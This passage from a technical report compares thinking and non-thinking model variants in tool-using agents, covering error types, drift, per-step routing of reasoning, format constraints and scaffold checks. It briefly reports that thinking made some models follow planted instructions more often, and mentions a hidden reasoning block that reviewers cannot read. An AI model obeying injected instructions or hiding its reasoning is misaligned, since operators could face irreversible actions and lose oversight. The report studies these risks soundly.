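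The two variants may well differ in how severe their errors are, but it is hard to predict which would make the worse ones. Turning thinking on in Qwen3-4B nearly eliminated unnecessary tool calls but made the model miss more necessary ones. That would usually be a good trade where calls move money or delete files, since an agent that does nothing seldom causes irreversible damage. But thinking also made Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash follow planted instructions more often, which may lead an agent to take actions that its operator can't undo.

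### Changes to the scaffold or the model

Both variants must handle small changes to their tools, such as reordered fields or a renamed parameter. Reasoning may help a model work out what a renamed parameter means, but neither ThinkingBox nor *Humanity's First Exam* provides evidence on this.

A reasoning variant is probably more sensitive to a change of scaffold, because the new scaffold also has to handle its reasoning traces correctly. Microsoft recommends replaying the same recorded output through both the training and evaluation software to confirm that they extract identical tool names and arguments. The same check would help an operator who moves a reasoning agent to a new scaffold.

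A provider can also change a hosted model, or the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 37.9% in Microsoft's first post but 32.1% in Li and colleagues' later paper, although both used 507 tasks and 20 runs per task. Random variation between runs would explain a difference of only about one point. The settings, the test software or the hosted model may have changed, so the gap doesn't prove there was an unannounced update to the model. Still, an operator who relied on the first figure would have overestimated the later score by nearly 6 points.

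Such updates can affect both variants, but the reasoning variant has more settings that can change, including the default effort level and the rule for when an adaptive model skips thinking. This is a reason to expect more drift in the reasoning variant, but not evidence of it. An operator can check for drift by rerunning a fixed set of tasks at intervals. Thirty tasks would be enough to detect a collapse in performance, but detecting a 5-point drop would take several hundred.

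## How can a system use each variant where it is more reliable?

An operator can use different variants for different parts of a task. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that turning thinking on in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 raised their scores on perception and planning, but significantly lowered their success at precise actions such as alignment and navigation. A system could turn thinking on only for the parts of a task where it helps, if it can identify them.

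### Thinking at some steps and not others

The simplest design is a fixed rule in the scaffold. A refund agent might look up a booking with thinking off, turn it on to decide whether the customer qualifies, and turn it off again to send the confirmation. This rule is easy to inspect, but its author has to know in advance which steps are hard. On Anthropic's service, the scaffold should also switch modes only between complete tool-use turns.

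Another option is to train the model to make this choice. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, observed that reasoning at one step often supports several later actions. Their method, RACE, starts with a successful run in which the model reasoned throughout. It keeps the reasoning at the first step and tests each later step in turn:

1. Delete the reasoning at that step, leaving all actions and results in place.
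2. Measure how much probability the model still gives to the original action at that step and at every later one.
3. If no action loses more than a set amount, keep the deletion. Otherwise, restore the reasoning.

The loss for each action is

d = ℓ(with the reasoning) − ℓ(without it)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the action's tokens. This is cheap to compute because the model doesn't have to generate new actions. The model then trains on the shortened runs, and the same procedure continues during reinforcement learning.

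Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on simulated science tasks (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), app use (AppWorld) and questions that require searching (DeepSearch). They compared RACE with similar training that did not remove any reasoning.

| Benchmark | Success, ordinary training | Success, RACE | Reasoning tokens saved | Steps without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 32% | 70% |
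| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 80% | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 46% | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 35.0% | 62% | 6% |

Success changed by at most 1.4 points, so RACE saved money without making the agent noticeably better or worse. These averages don't show whether repeated runs became more or less consistent.

In *Switch-Reasoner* (2026), the model either answers directly or calls a virtual thinking tool, so each choice is visible in the log. In *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the model chooses between written reasoning and a short hidden block that a reviewer can't read.

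Models may not make this choice well without training. When Cheng and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3.5-9B a thinking tool, the change in its success rate ranged from −3.5 to +1.1 points. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) likewise found that models don't reliably pick the best way to plan a task.

### Reasoning only when it helps with instructions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured how reasoning affects instruction-following and tested four remedies for the harm it does. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, the latter a set of 1,150 instructions that each combine several rules. The score on both benchmarks is the share of rules the model follows. On ComplexBench, a model that breaks one rule also fails every rule that depends on it.

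The models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B and also included DeepSeek and Claude models. The researchers prompted each model either to answer directly or to write out its thinking first. Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 12 of the 13 models in the main results, and the average change across all 13 was −5.6 points. Llama-3-8B lost the most, falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. The one exception was Mixtral-8x7B, which rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. On ComplexBench, every model did worse with reasoning.

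These results mostly come from prompting models to reason, and turning on a built-in thinking mode had a much smaller effect. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 points below on ComplexBench, though those two models also differ in training.

The scoring may also exaggerate the harm. In one example, Claude had to write an Italian haiku without commas. The poem had none, but the response was marked as failing because the thinking text contained some. If the scoring program often counted the thinking as part of the answer, some of the drop doesn't reflect a failure to follow instructions.

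Li and colleagues also read the responses where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON and follow rules that went against habit, such as ending a letter with a phone number and no full stop. It hurt when a model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or added an explanation or translation that broke one.

The researchers suggest that reasoning draws the model's *attention* away from the rules. Attention is the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They marked the parts of each prompt that state a rule, then averaged the attention to those parts while the model wrote its answer. This average was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell further when reasoning made the result worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

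This account is plausible but unproven. Attention weights add up to 1, so a reasoning trace spreads them over more text and can lower the average weight on the prompt without doing any harm. The larger drop in failed cases is better evidence, but it is only a correlation. The published comparisons also come from just two models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Longer reasoning didn't consistently do more harm, as the correlation between its length and its effect ranged from −0.18 to +0.15.

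The four remedies were:

- **Worked examples:** the prompt includes corrected versions of typical failures.
- **Self-reflection:** the model checks its answer in a second call and revises it if necessary.
- **Self-selection:** the model first decides whether reasoning would help.
- **Classifier:** a separate model, trained on cases where reasoning did or didn't help, makes that decision.

The table averages the published IFEval scores of the 13 models.

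| Set-up | Average score | Change from always reasoning | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 63.8% | +5.6 | −3.4 to +16.2 |
| Always reason | 58.2% | – | – |
| Worked examples | 49.3% | −8.9 | −32.7 to +8.3 |
| Self-reflection | 62.4% | +4.2 | −5.7 to +16.6 |
| Self-selection | 57.5% | −0.7 | −23.3 to +5.0 |
| Classifier | 63.1% | +4.9 | −1.3 to +11.1 |

The classifier recovered most of the loss, but on average it did no better than never reasoning. Only three models scored higher with it than when answering directly. Self-reflection beat direct answers in seven models, but it requires a second call.

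The remedies ranked differently on ComplexBench. Self-selection improved every model's score compared with always reasoning, although models tended to choose reasoning too often. Self-reflection lowered most models' scores. Llama-3.1-70B scored 66.8% with direct answers, 60.2% with reasoning, 66.7% with self-selection and 67.8% with the classifier.

Each target model needs its own classifier, trained on examples of its responses with and without reasoning. The classifiers' accuracy on validation cases was usually 75–92%. But if reasoning rarely helps, a classifier that always predicted it wouldn't help would also score well. A builder should therefore compare any such router with always using reasoning and with never using it.

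### Giving each mode its own part of the network

A router helps only if the setting it chooses takes effect, and hybrid models often continue to reason in the visible answer when thinking is off. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by changing the network. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert has two copies of every feed-forward part, one for each mode, and shares everything else. The last on/off marker in the prompt determines which copies the model uses for the whole response.

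During training, each copy learns only from examples of its own mode. The model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original but uses about the same computation per token, because only one copy runs.

Wang and colleagues trained it on 27,000 reasoning traces and 27,000 direct answers, and compared it with an ordinary network that they fine-tuned to switch modes. The table shows results on AIME24 with thinking off. It also includes the original instruct models, which cannot switch modes.

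| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary network | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, Path-Lock Expert | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, original instruct model | 63.3% | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary network | 3.3% | 1,037 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Path-Lock Expert | 26.0% | 1,329 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original instruct model | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

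With thinking on, the Qwen3 version scored 61.3% and the ordinary network scored 60.0%, so separating the modes did not harm reasoning. On the easier MATH500, accuracy with thinking off was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (82.4% vs. 83.3%), but answers were about a third shorter.

The original Qwen3 instruct model was far more accurate on AIME24 than Path-Lock Expert with thinking off, apparently because it reasons at length in its visible answer. A strict "no thinking" mode can therefore reduce accuracy on hard problems. Such a mode suits an operator who needs short, predictable responses for easy steps.

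Wang and colleagues tested mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions but not agents. An agent that switched modes between steps would probably also have to reprocess its whole history, because the selected copies handle both the input and the answer.

### Planning with thinking and acting without it

Splitting the work between a planner and its helpers avoids switching modes within one conversation. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* tested this division of work with Qwen3-8B in every role. The planner, or orchestrator, divided each task into parts and sent them to helpers that searched the web, ran code or read files. The researchers switched thinking on and off separately for the orchestrator and the helpers. MuSiQue, in the last column, is a set of questions that each need several pieces of information.

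| Thinking on for | GAIA | AIME | GPQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7% | 20.0% | 42.4% | 11.0% |
| Helpers only | 15.8% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 14.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% | 14.0% |
| Everyone | 24.8% | 55.0% | 58.6% | 15.0% |

Most of the benefit came from letting the orchestrator think. Letting the helpers think as well raised the GAIA score by only 1.8 points, or three tasks out of 165. Orchestrator thinking added just 0.6 seconds to an average of 7.9 seconds per question, because it cut tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. Helper thinking added 6.1 seconds. When the orchestrator could think, helpers with 1.7 billion parameters did as well on GAIA as those with 8 billion.

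Splitting the roles isn't always necessary. A single Qwen3-8B agent with thinking enabled and direct access to the tools scored 21.8% on GAIA, nearly as high as the split system. The split helped more on AIME, where the single agent scored 40.0%.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion but compares different model families. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 generated correct plans in 93.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 20.0%, but R1 made correct tool calls in only 16.2% of cases and GPT-4o in 89.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking reached 86.5% on the same tool test, so thinking doesn't necessarily cause poor tool calls. Zhou and colleagues recommend letting an instruct model act while a reasoning model reviews its attempts. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found that pairs of different models generally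 did better on web tasks than one model in both roles, though the paired models weren't variants of the same model.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* points out two further risks in the handover. The executor may depart from a good plan or faithfully follow a bad one. To prevent departures, the paper uses a fixed router that sends each type of plan to a program built to carry it out, which closed much of the gap. To deal with bad plans, the scaffold could return unexpected tool results to the planner, so that an executor without thinking doesn't have to decide whether the plan still makes sense.

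### Formatting the answer in a second pass

A system can also separate reasoning from formatting by having the model answer in ordinary text, then using a second call to rewrite that answer in the required format. Lee and colleagues found that the second call raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 9.2 for thinking. However, it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, whereas thinking lowered it in 11. The second call is therefore the safer remedy for an instruct variant, but it roughly doubles token use.

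A model can also reason and format its answer in a single call, which takes less compute. The method in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model reason freely and applies the format rules only when the model starts its final answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Decoding* that this added fewer than 15 tokens. With the similar method in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning leaves an empty answer.

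Nguyen and colleagues also show when enforcing a format can't hurt. Suppose the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the rules permit the correct answer. Then

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct) / Z

Z is the product of the permitted tokens' total probabilities at each token of the correct answer, so it can't exceed 1. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and Z is 0.8, the constraint raises that probability to 75%.

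Rules about permitted values helped more than rules about format alone. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and requiring exactly four letters ruled out many wrong answers. Such rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. A refund agent's schema could similarly accept only booking numbers from the customer's account, though the agent could still choose the wrong booking.

### What checks outside the model can catch

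Checks in the scaffold work with either variant, but each covers only some failures.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Missing fields, wrong data types, invented tools | Valid calls with the wrong tool or values; calls the parser never finds |
| Retry after an error | Malformed calls, temporary tool failures | Wrong choices that produce no error |
| Final-state check | Wrong, missing and extra changes to the data | Misleading messages, private records read without permission |

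Suppose 4% of an agent's calls are malformed and another 4% are valid calls that refund the wrong booking. If errors on each attempt are independent, two retries reduce the malformed share to 0.04^3, or about 0.006%. The wrong refunds stay at about 4% because valid calls don't trigger a retry. In practice, retries help less, since the context that caused one malformed call may cause another. A retry can also pay the customer twice if the first refund succeeded but its confirmation got lost, unless the tool recognises the repeated request.

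Validation also depends on the parser reading the call correctly. Red Hat, a software company, describes parsers that keep only the first of several calls, or pass on empty values because a model wrote "parameters" instead of "arguments". Red Hat gives no failure rates, but a builder can check for these faults by comparing a sample of raw outputs with the calls the scaffold ran.

Of the three, only a final-state check can catch a confident wrong choice. Benchmarks include the correct final state, but an operator usually doesn't have it for a new request. The operator can still check rules that every correct result must satisfy, for example that a refund doesn't exceed the payment. Such rules wouldn't catch a refund of the right size on the wrong booking, so a person should approve actions that are hard to reverse.

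### A test that a builder can run

A builder can compare the variants on the agent's own work:

1. **Collect about 100 tasks.** Give each one a fixed starting state and a checked final state. In about a quarter of them, the right action should be to decline, ask a question or change nothing.
2. **Use one scaffold.** Keep the tools, instructions and model version the same, with thinking on in one set-up and off in the other. Use the recommended sampling settings and a generous token limit for each. Check the responses to confirm that thinking was really on or off, and that the scaffold returned earlier traces correctly.
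3. **Run every task at least five times in each set-up.** Reset the data before each run, and alternate between the set-ups so that a change to a hosted model affects both.
4. **Keep four separate scores.** A single total could hide a serious weakness.

| Score | What to count |
|---|---|
| Format | Share of calls that are valid on the first attempt, before any repair or retry |
| Restraint | Unnecessary calls and missed calls, counted separately |
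| Outcome | Share of runs with the correct final state, share of tasks correct in every run, and each serious error |
| Cost | Total spending divided by correct runs, plus typical and slowest completion times |

If the two variants get different results on 15% of tasks, running each variant once on 100 tasks is enough to detect a gap of about 10 percentage points in success rate. The builder can also test a mixed design that switches between them, but should choose the switching rules on one half of the tasks and test them on the other.

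The separate scores can also help the builder choose what to change. If the reasoning variant scores lower mainly because of format errors, constrained decoding or a second pass may fix them with thinking left on. If it misses too many necessary tool calls, enforcing a format won't help. The builder could instead turn thinking off for the steps where the model decides whether to call a tool, then rerun the test.
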